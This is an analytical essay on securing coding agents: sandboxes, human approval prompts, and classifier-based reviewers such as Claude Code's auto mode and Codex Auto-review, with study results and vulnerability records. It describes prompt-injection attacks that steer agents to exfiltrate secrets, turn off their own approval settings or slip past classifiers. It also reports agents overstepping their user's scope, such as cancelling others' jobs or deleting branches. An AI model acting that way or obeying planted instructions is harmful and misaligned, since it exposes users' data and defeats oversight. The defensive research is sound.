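A better approach is to constrain only the actions that affect the host or an outside service. The agent can have an unrestricted shell inside a sandbox that holds no valuable credentials and has little or no network access. To affect anything outside the sandbox, it has to use narrow tools, such as one that proposes a change to a particular repository or installs a named package from an approved source. GitHub's Agentic Workflows already handle proposed changes in a similar way.

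Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, make a similar distinction within the programs that an agent writes. The agent can perform any computation that has no effect outside the program. Operations with outside effects, such as opening a file, must satisfy the user's policies, and a type checker rejects unsafe programs before they run. This supports the idea that an agent can compute freely while its outside effects are strictly controlled. It doesn't solve the problem of running a project's existing tests, which may be in any language and weren't written to satisfy such a checker.

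With this division, designers no longer have to anticipate every command in the interface or write sandbox rules to judge whether the user wanted a message or a deployment. It works best when the job needs few effects outside the sandbox. An agent that fixes bugs may need only to propose a change at the end, but one that administers servers would need so many tools, with such broad parameters, that the interface might allow nearly as much as an unrestricted shell.

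The agent's finished code also has to leave the sandbox at some point. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an agent steered by an injected prompt can reference a malicious package in the project's code instead of downloading it, and the developer may then install the package when the build fails. The agent can also write a harmful web request into the program instead of sending it directly. A tool that proposes changes can check their target repository and branch, but it can't easily detect whether the code is malicious.

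## Approval by a person who sees the action first

A person can sometimes judge what ordinary code can't, such as whether the user wanted an action. In previewed approval, the harness shows an action to a person and carries it out only if the person agrees.

This control is partly deterministic, because a properly working harness blocks the action until the person answers, whatever the planted text says. But the answer depends on what the person notices, and an attacker can try to make the action look routine.

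### What makes an approval valid

An approval protects against a steered model only if it meets five conditions:

- The preview shows the real action in full.
- The approver can understand it.
- The decision comes before the action has any effect.
- The approval covers only that action.
- The agent can't change the settings that determine when the harness asks.

The harness has to show the reviewer the call it is about to execute, because a model steered by injected instructions may describe that call misleadingly. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, recommend taking the tool, file and recipient from a trusted record instead of the agent's own account, and checking the request again if any of its details change after the review.

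A person can't always tell what a shell command will do from its text. A command that runs a project's tests may be only a few words long, but its effects depend on files that the approval prompt doesn't display, so someone who approves it is agreeing to run code they haven't seen.

An action can also look harmless because the evidence against it is in earlier steps. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, which it later asks to send to the auditor. The user has permitted the tool and the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable, so an approval prompt that shows only this step gives the user no reason to refuse.

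Some users understand the actions they are asked to approve better than others do. Anthropic originally relied on approval for Claude Code because most of that product's users can read shell commands. It doesn't expect the same of Cowork's users. Anthropic also expects supervision to become harder, even for developers, as agents write more ambitious commands.

### Trusting a folder, approving a plan and reviewing afterwards

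Several other decisions look like previewed approval but give less protection.

When they first open a folder, coding agents often ask whether the user trusts it. The user answers before seeing any action, and the answer applies to whatever the folder's files later cause the agent to do.

Approving a plan is more informative, but the plan usually just describes what the agent intends to do. The agent may read hostile text after the user approves the plan and then do something else. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites evidence that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its actions. That would be reasonable with CaMeL, whose interpreter refuses calls that aren't in the plan, but an ordinary agent has no such mechanism.

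Reviewing an agent's work afterwards can catch malicious code before anyone uses it, but it can't recall data that the agent has already sent. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that some actions also leave no trace in the finished code. Reviewing a pull request comes too late to stop the commands the agent ran while preparing it, but it does let a person inspect the changes before merging them into the main project.

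People also find later review difficult. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, though their success at finding defects varied a lot. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. Among those whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65% became more likely to approve.

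*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, found that they combine setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. Each method can compensate for some weaknesses of the others, but none replaces a decision about a specific action before it happens.

### Flaws in the trust question

Claude Code's folder-trust question has had at least three kinds of flaw.

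In some versions of Claude Code, the project's code could run before the user had answered, because Claude Code processed project settings at start-up. *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a flaw of this kind that Anthropic fixed in version 1.0.111. Anthropic now advises developers of similar products to treat opening a project or loading its configuration like an incoming request from the internet.

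The question, "Do you trust the files in this folder?", was also unclear. According to GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), it didn't properly explain that answering "yes" allowed Claude Code to execute files in the folder without asking again. Anthropic reworded the warning to make this clear but didn't change the software's behaviour.

A later flaw let a new project pass as one the user already trusted. Versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 relied on a file in the repository to decide whether a folder was trusted, but didn't validate the file's contents, so a malicious repository could skip the trust question. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry *CVE-2026-40068* (2026) records a fix in version 2.1.84. The earlier repair delayed project settings until the user answered yes to the trust question, so it couldn't help if the software wrongly concluded that the user had already done so.

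### When the agent can turn approval off

An agent must not control its own approval settings, but CVE-2025-53773, a flaw in GitHub Copilot, allowed this. Maloyan and Namiot explain that Copilot could write to its configuration folder by default. One setting there made the software approve every tool call automatically. Planted text could lead Copilot to change this setting, and it could then run commands without asking the user for approval.

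The developers hadn't regarded the setting as security-sensitive. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2025 by requiring the user to explicitly enable automatic approval. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025) gives the flaw a severity of 7.8 out of 10.

NVIDIA recommends a stricter general rule that stops an agent from modifying its application's configuration files even with the user's approval. The user must edit them directly. This is inconvenient when the user wants the agent to help with its own set-up, but it prevents one careless click from turning off all later approval prompts.

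### When an approved tool changes

The operator of a remote tool can change it after a user has approved it, in which case the user has approved only the earlier version. Security researchers call a malicious change of this kind a "rug pull".

Maloyan and Namiot describe a proposed fix called the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, which gives each tool a cryptographic identity and versions that nobody can alter. The harness could then treat a new version as a new tool and ask for approval again. This would reveal changes to a tool's published definition but might miss changes in how the operator's server handles calls, so the tool would still need narrow permissions.

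### The study of 1,053 testers

Even a technically sound approval prompt helps only if people refuse dangerous actions. To measure how often they do, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being studied.

Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and Anthropic recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it, because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also tested the same commands on the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode.

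The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts.

The fall is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as requests accumulate. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

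The testers had no work of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful than a developer who could lose a real project. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas an attacker would try to make a command fit the user's task. The study could therefore overstate or understate how often people miss real attacks.

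Anthropic commissioned the study and published it while making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. Its article doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in this experiment. The comparison is incomplete without that figure, because a reviewer who refused everything would catch every dangerous command.

Still, these limits probably don't change the main conclusion, because the testers missed so many commands. If real developers caught three times as many, they would still approve about 59% of such commands.

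*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) also found that people rarely notice an attack. Its 303 participants did realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or working on code, with an agent that the researchers had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed the attack, and technical experts did worse than others in some scenarios. The percentage isn't comparable with Anthropic's because the participants weren't answering permission prompts, but the experiment was independent of vendors and didn't prepare people to look for danger.

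### What a high approval rate can't show

In May 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts. By August, it put the figure at 97%. It takes such high rates as a sign that many users approve by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The approval rate alone can't distinguish careful users from careless ones. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 requests are harmful. One user refuses all 10, along with 290 harmless requests that don't suit the task. Another refuses 300 requests at random. Both approve 97%, but the second user will probably stop none of the harmful requests. The increase from 93% to 97% could likewise mean either that users became less attentive or that Claude proposed fewer commands they disliked.

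Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they are willing to disagree with the agent, at least when they have something substantial to read. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 65% said they intervened because an agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. The gap between 39% and 3% may reflect how often plans are unsatisfactory more than how carefully people read prompts.

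Surveys provide more direct evidence of inattention, though they rely on self-reports. In Wu and colleagues' sample, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The types included running destructive commands, reading sensitive files and accessing the internet. The rate was 61% among careful code reviewers and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

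Knowing about the danger didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported knowing of none. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions carelessly. The association remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, but it doesn't show that knowing about incidents makes people careless.

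Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

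### Showing people more

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better preview would help. They gave each of 80 volunteers 12 requests from an agent to approve or refuse. Half of the requests violated the user's stated restrictions. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces, with 20 volunteers per interface.

| Preview | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
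|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Also the exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The interface in the last row shows the user's restriction as a quotation, the exact action, and the combined effect of that action and the earlier steps. In the invoice example, it shows that the attachment contains raw invoice data and that the agent is about to send it to the auditor. The user can open the events that support this description.

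Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of reorganising it is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the new layout reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each interface.

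The volunteers' situation was also unusual because half of the requests they saw were unsafe. A developer who has approved hundreds of harmless commands has much less reason to be suspicious, and Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to be the main risk when violations are rare. The rates in the table are therefore probably lower than they would be in ordinary use, and the comparison between interfaces is more informative than any single rate.

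The interface depends on software that tracks where each file's contents came from. In a separate test, this software detected 89.2% of violations. If it misses a connection, the preview may be clear but wrong, and may reassure the user about a harmful action. Hossain and colleagues therefore want each claim to link to its evidence and the interface to show where evidence is missing.

Other findings support giving people something they can check quickly. Li and colleagues concluded that effective warnings interrupt the user's work and take little effort to verify. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected diffs, which show the exact changes to a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive data without close review.

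### Which actions need a prompt

An agent can perform hundreds of actions in one task, so most products and proposals divide actions into tiers. The published schemes differ in which actions they assign to each tier.

| Scheme | No prompt | Prompt | Blocked even with approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code at launch | Reading | Writing, shell commands and network access | None listed |
| NVIDIA | Reading and writing in the workspace, plus specific permitted operations | Anything that no other rule covers | Access to critical files outside the workspace, and changes to the agent's configuration |
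| *Securing Computer-Use Agents* | Low-risk navigation, with logging and later checks | High-impact actions | None listed |

Claude Code's original scheme was simple, but it produced many approval prompts because coding involves constantly writing and running commands. Anthropic noticed approval fatigue within weeks. NVIDIA's scheme uses a sandbox to make ordinary work safe enough to proceed without asking, and keeps approval as an infrequent fallback.

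*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) sorts actions by their possible impact. It says that payments, deletion, credentials, permission changes and outside messages each need an explicit rule, though not necessarily the same one. This approach matches people's worries more closely than NVIDIA's scheme does, but it is harder to enforce. Code can check whether a file is inside the workspace, but deciding whether a change is "high-impact" may require judgement, which shouldn't be left to a steered model.

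Practitioners' preferences resemble a mixture of these schemes. Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 98% were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, and 69% were less willing to allow deletion. About 62% would never grant access to sensitive data, and 56% would never grant administrator privileges. But reading can be risky too, because an agent that reads a credential file may be preparing to leak it, and reading is also how planted text reaches the model. Letting an agent read without approval is a sensible default for a project's own files, but not for the whole computer.

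The number of approval prompts also depends on how easily users can undo an action. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* recommends drafts, dry runs and recoverable deletion where possible. If an agent can only draft emails, for example, it doesn't need permission for each draft, and the user can concentrate on deciding whether to send it.

### Why remembered approvals are risky

Many tools can remember an approval so the user doesn't have to answer the same question again. NVIDIA opposes this for any action that would otherwise break the sandbox's rules. Its example is a shell's start-up file, which the user might let the agent edit once for a legitimate reason. If the tool remembers that approval, a model steered by injected instructions can later add malicious code to the file without the user being asked again.

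A remembered approval covers a type of action, although the user judged only one instance of it. Salerno and colleagues add that repeated approval may be a sign of fatigue rather than a stable preference. A tool that turns repeated approvals into a permanent rule would then allow future actions because the user had stopped paying attention.

Asking for approval every time causes fatigue. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that bypasses permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. If a tool doesn't let users save their approvals, some will turn the prompts off completely.

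NVIDIA's position is workable mainly because its scheme lets the agent do ordinary work without asking for approval. Rules that allow routine actions inside the sandbox can stay in force, since the sandbox limits the damage. Requiring fresh approval for each exception to the sandbox seems right, because these are the actions an attacker most needs and a well-configured agent should seldom need them.

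### Would fewer prompts make people more careful?

Asking people for approval less often is meant to leave them more attention for each request, but the available studies give only limited support to the idea that fewer prompts alone lead to better decisions. Salerno and colleagues quote one practitioner who had to click every ten seconds and felt that this defeated the purpose of using an agent.

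In Anthropic's experiment, even testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session approved it about 83% of the time, so fatigue can't explain most of the misses, though it may explain the later decline in detection.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared ways of asking users for permission. The analysis covered 113 people without software backgrounds, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying travel insurance, went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or refused every action and blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. Another group first set rules for four types of consequence, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

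The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. But the second group blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw. "Allow" rules automatically approved only 15 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

The experiment doesn't show that fewer prompts made people careless, because the second group had also set rules, which may have made its members feel they had already dealt with the risks. An 18-action session is probably too short to cause much fatigue. Some of the "excessive" actions were also ones a person might reasonably welcome. For example, 88% of the group that judged every action approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Still, having fewer prompts didn't lead people to refuse more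 of them.

Better previews and fewer prompts are more promising together, because asking less often makes it practical to show people enough to decide well. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people using the consequence-based preview took a median of 33 seconds per decision. At that speed, 100 prompts a day would take about 55 minutes, which few developers would accept, while five would take less than three minutes.

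Some serious actions still need a person's approval, because technical controls may not account for what the user wants. A command to deploy software, for example, can be disastrous if it runs on the wrong day. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted an agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. Anthropic argues for automatic review by default but still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

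Current products often make this division difficult. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control, especially between the academic proposals and the commercial products. Hossain and colleagues suggest using automatic checks for clear cases and sending uncertain ones to a person, with a statement of what evidence is missing. That statement gives the person a better chance of asking the right question before approving the action.

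## Approval by a second model

An approval classifier can examine every action an agent proposes because, unlike a person, it doesn't get tired. In its study of 1,053 testers, Anthropic found that the classifier's block rate stayed flat however long a session lasted.

Like a person's judgement, though, the classifier's is probabilistic, and an attacker can look for actions that it misjudges.

Approval classifiers and anomaly detection both look for suspicious behaviour, but a classifier judges a call before it runs, whereas anomaly detection watches what processes do. If an agent asks to run a project's tests, the classifier has to decide from the command and the conversation so far. If one of the tests then connects to an unfamiliar server, only anomaly detection could catch this.

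### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one check on what the agent reads and another on what it does. They work as follows:

1. When a tool returns a result, such as a web page, a file or the output of a command, a detector on Anthropic's servers scans it for attempts to redirect the agent. If the detector finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to the agent's context. The agent still receives the text.
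2. The agent proposes an action, and Claude Code compares it with the user's own rules. Actions that only read, and edits to files inside the project, generally go ahead without review. Edits to protected files, such as Claude Code's settings, don't.
3. Almost everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier. It first gives a yes-or-no verdict without any reasoning, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. Most actions pass this check and run.
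4. If the first check flags an action, the classifier considers the same material again, this time reasoning before it gives a final verdict.
5. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude receives the reason, along with an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block.
6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user for approval instead.

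The classifier's instructions list more than 20 kinds of action to block, such as sending internal data to outsiders, disabling logs and running code from untrusted repositories. They tell the classifier to judge an action by its effect, not its wording. For example, if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should evaluate the script. The classifier must also decide whether the user authorised the action. A request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them.

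In auto mode, Claude Code blocks an action if the classifier gives no verdict, according to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*. But the limit on repeated blocks has become weaker for unattended runs. Claude Code originally ended such a run at the limit because there was nobody to ask. It now refuses the action and lets Claude continue. This is convenient for long jobs, but it gives a model steered by an injection more chances to find an action that the classifier will allow.

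Auto mode also doesn't limit what an approved command can reach. If the classifier allows a harmful command and the user hasn't turned on the sandbox, the command runs with the user's full access.

### What the classifier doesn't read

The classifier receives the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the tool results and the agent's own explanations.

Planted text usually enters the conversation through tool results, so removing them keeps that text away from the classifier. In Anthropic's example, a file tells the agent to send the project's secrets to a web address. The classifier never receives the file, but it can still detect that the upload is unrelated to the user's request. Anthropic also leaves out the agent's explanations because the agent might give a persuasive but false reason for a dangerous action, such as prior approval from the user.

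Anthropic also found that including the explanations and tool results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Removing the user's messages along with the explanations and tool results gave the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The classifier often can't check where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up. It also can't look up who owns the job.

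The classifier receives the contents of CLAUDE.md, so outside text can still reach it through that file. This is another reason to let only the user change CLAUDE.md.

The classifier also relies heavily on the user's words. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much access various agent defences leave open, tested auto mode by making the agent propose particular calls. Auto mode allowed every call tested when the instruction for it was in the user's message. This is reasonable if the user meant the instruction, but it would help an attacker who tricks someone into pasting a hostile prompt, as in Anthropic's phishing exercise.

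Anthropic's partial answer is "hard denies", actions that the classifier is designed never to approve, even if the user asks for them. These include sending code or secrets to outsiders. The classifier still has to recognise these actions, so the rule is less dependable than a network block.

A similar problem arises when an agent delegates work to a second agent. The first agent's instructions take the place of the user's message, so a task that no user requested could appear authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the second agent starts, and then each action the second agent takes. It reviews the work again at the end, after the actions have happened. If it finds a problem then, the first agent still receives the result, with a warning attached.

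### Anthropic's first tests

In March 2026, Anthropic reported results for the first check alone and for both checks together.

| Test set | Measure | First check | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | False positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to exfiltrate data | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

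The second check makes auto mode much less disruptive by reducing the number of wrongly blocked actions from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless calls. But it also clears some dangerous actions that the first check had correctly flagged.

The 17% miss rate comes from about nine missed actions. With so few cases, the true rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as having the user's consent. A user who says "clean up the PR", for instance, may not mean that the agent can overwrite the branch's history.

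These 52 actions were cases of overeagerness, in which an agent tries to help the user but goes further than the user would allow. None involved injection, so the 17% figure doesn't show how well the classifier catches injected actions. Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly to overeagerness and honest mistakes because it had real examples of both. Injected actions might be easier to catch, since the user has no reason to want them, or harder, since an attacker can choose an action that resembles the user's task.

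The exfiltration test is closer to injection because attackers often want to steal data. However, it used generated attempts, which may not resemble a real attacker's.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The improved classifier also did better on attacks that Apollo had kept back, catching about half of those it had previously missed, though it now missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

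Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because users of the two modes may have been doing different work. The safety systems may also have flagged more trivial problems in auto mode sessions, which would make the rate of serious harm look lower.

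### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, depends more on the sandbox. Codex runs most actions inside the sandbox without review, and a second agent judges requests to go beyond it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three, whereas with manual approval it would have asked 720 times.

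The reviewer also receives more information than Claude Code's classifier does. According to OpenAI's documentation for the feature, *Auto-review*, the reviewer gets relevant tool outputs and the messages that the agent has shown the user, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run its own read-only checks, though it rarely does. The reviewer may therefore be able to find out who owns a job before the agent cancels it. However, text planted in a tool output can reach the reviewer too.

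Codex ends the current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can override a refusal, but only for one retry of the same action, and the reviewer can refuse it again. An approval should cover only one action, and this override comes closer to that than a remembered approval does.

In tests, Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved. It refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic injection cases involving remote code execution, stolen secrets or uploads to outsiders. When Trębacz and colleagues included other injection cases, such as deleting or tampering with data, the refusal rate for injection cases fell to 90.2%. They say the reviewer allowed most of the missed actions because it judged them not serious enough to refuse, and that researchers often agreed.

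OpenAI's 9.7% miss rate for overeager actions is lower than Anthropic's 17%, but OpenAI's cases were synthetic and Anthropic's were real, so we can't tell from these rates which reviewer is better. Trębacz and colleagues also found that attackers could sometimes mislead Auto-review into approving commands. They don't expect systems of this kind to provide deterministic guarantees. Auto-review can't stop harm that the agent does inside the sandbox, because it never receives those actions.

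### An injection test of both products

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested both products against indirect injection in an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with attacks aimed at serious harm such as data theft, financial fraud or credential phishing. Anthropic had no access to the scenarios beforehand.

| Agent | Attack success rate without a classifier | With a classifier |
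|---|---|---|
| Latest Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Three Claude models, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, faced the attacks in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against them. The same models resisted nearly all the attacks without auto mode, so the test is good evidence of the models' resistance but provides very little evidence about the classifier. If the 0.09% success rate without auto mode is an average over these three models, auto mode had only about two successful attacks in 2,160 attempts to prevent.

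In the test, the attack success rate with Auto-review was about 69% lower than in Codex's Full Access mode. However, Full Access also turns off the sandbox, so the reviewer may account for only part of the reduction.

The result of zero is also less precise than it would be with 720 different attacks, because the ten runs of each scenario used the same attack. If 4% of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 72 would still contain no vulnerable ones about one time in 20.

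Both agents used Trajectory Labs' browser integration, without the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own browser extensions, so Anthropic advises reading the results as a measure of the underlying model rather than of a complete product. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't in the results, so the attacks weren't adapted to any of the systems tested. Both products have changed since the tests. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results in August, and Anthropic has been moving Claude Code's checks to its own servers.

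Willison (2026) wanted more independent confirmation of the result. Later that month, Willison's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) relayed a report from the security researcher Johann Rehberger of an attack on auto mode that worked 80% of the time. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes another attack, on agents that were checking a library for security problems. Instructions planted in the library's source code led to remote code execution in both Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review. Neither finding gives an overall failure rate, but they show that the zero result doesn't hold for attacks designed for auto mode, or for every kind of work a coding agent does.

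### Why another test found an 81% miss rate

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. Claude had to cancel jobs on a shared computer cluster, restart services, or delete stored files or branches. For example, a request might refer to "the stale jobs" for a range of tickets when only some of the matching jobs belonged to the user. For each request, the researchers had a list of the items Claude was allowed to change.

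Claude attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them were unsafe by this standard. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, a miss rate of 81.0%.

Of those 115 misses, 51 were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without running the classifier. The simulated services kept their records in project files, and Claude edited them directly when it couldn't find the expected command. This setup probably exaggerates the problem for services such as cloud storage, whose records aren't normally in the project folder. But some projects contain files that control live systems, and edits to those files would also skip the classifier.

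The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it reviewed. It blocked 29.7% of the unsafe ones and 31.9% of the safe ones, so its verdicts were about as good as chance.

Ji and colleagues emphasise that the 81% and Anthropic's 17% measure different things. Anthropic's 52 actions came from real sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so many of them were probably easier to recognise as excessive. In the benchmark, permitted and forbidden items are side by side and have similar names. The 81% also includes file edits that the classifier never received. Neither figure measures injection, since the benchmark has no attacker.

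### What the classifier needed to know

A follow-up study suggests that many of these misses came from missing information. In November, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran the 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on Qwen Code, another coding agent. The classifiers missed 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code.

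Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool outputs. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files without saying whose. The answer key allowed only the user's own files. The classifier could not have known this, but a user asked to approve the deletion would have known which files they meant. Ji and colleagues described the answer key as a mechanical application of each request, but the 132 cases suggest that it often added conditions.

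Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests and submitted the same actions again.

| Product | Miss rate, original request | With the rules added | False positive rate, original request | With the rules added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The first column differs from the earlier results partly because the classifiers can give different verdicts on the same action. In three rounds on the same 24 actions, Claude Code's classifier missed 13, 10 and 16.

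Using a stronger model didn't help in the same way. The number of misses didn't fall for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, it fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to perform the second check, which Claude Code treats as a block. On another set of tasks, Claude Code blocked 134 of 224 harmless actions with the stronger model, up from 23.

Yang and colleagues also measured how much worse a classifier performs without tool outputs. They gave nine models the explicit rules and asked them to judge the same actions. For out-of-scope job cancellations, the miss rate was 60% without tool outputs and 4% with them. A command to cancel a job may contain only an identifier, while the owner's name is in the output of an earlier command. The higher miss rate is a serious drawback of withholding outputs to keep planted text away from the classifier. But the outputs in this comparison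 weren't designed to manipulate it, so the experiment doesn't show whether including them would be safe under attack.

In one run, Codex's reviewer approved 16 of the 30 medium-risk actions it had identified as having little authorisation, usually on the grounds that the effects were small or reversible. A user who has forbidden an action may not want the reviewer to allow it on those grounds.

The study offers little direct evidence about injection. Yang and colleagues also ran 244 AgentDojo injection cases with each product, but no out-of-scope actions reached the classifiers, so these cases could measure only false alarms.

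Stating the rules also changed the agents' behaviour. When the researchers repeated the tasks with the rules in the requests, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. A steered model might ignore the rules, but the classifier could still judge its actions against them. However, the researchers took the rules from the answer key, while users would have to think of them in advance.

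Anthropic says auto mode's classifier treats a user's statement such as "don't push" as a reason to block matching actions. But the classifier finds the statement by rereading the conversation, so the restriction can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long session. Anthropic advises users who need a firm guarantee to add a deny rule to the settings, because ordinary code enforces deny rules.

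## Anomaly detection: noticing what the other layers let through

Anomaly detection monitors what the agent's processes do after the other layers have let a command run, so it can catch a harmful test that an approval classifier allowed. It can also detect a harmful sequence of actions that each look acceptable alone, such as reading a credential and later sending a file to a permitted server.

### Three meanings of "anomaly"

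An action can count as anomalous if it breaks a fixed rule, differs from the agent's usual behaviour, or departs from what the user asked for. A detector built for one of these may miss the others.

A fixed rule might forbid the agent's processes from opening a private key. A single action can break the rule, and ordinary code can check for that action, so the control is deterministic. But somebody has to think of the rule in advance.

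Comparing an agent's actions with its usual behaviour could catch an attack that nobody anticipated, but agents vary a lot even when nothing is wrong. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpy*, ran 77 tasks three times each with three models and compared the commands, files and servers that the agent used. They calculated each item's share of the run's total. To score how similar two runs were, they took the smaller of the two shares for each item, added these up, and divided by the sum of the larger shares. Runs that use the same things in the same proportions score 1, and runs with nothing in common score 0.

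With GPT-5.6 Terra, runs of the same task had an average similarity of only 0.60, while sets that included runs of a very different task averaged 0.30. The score is therefore useful for telling tasks apart, but one unusual run is weak evidence of an attack. In one task, the agent had to find invented references in a bibliography. Two runs with another model never used curl, a program for making web requests. A third used it 32 times because the agent tried ordinary search engines after a reference database gave unclear matches. There was no attacker, and all three runs passed the task's tests.

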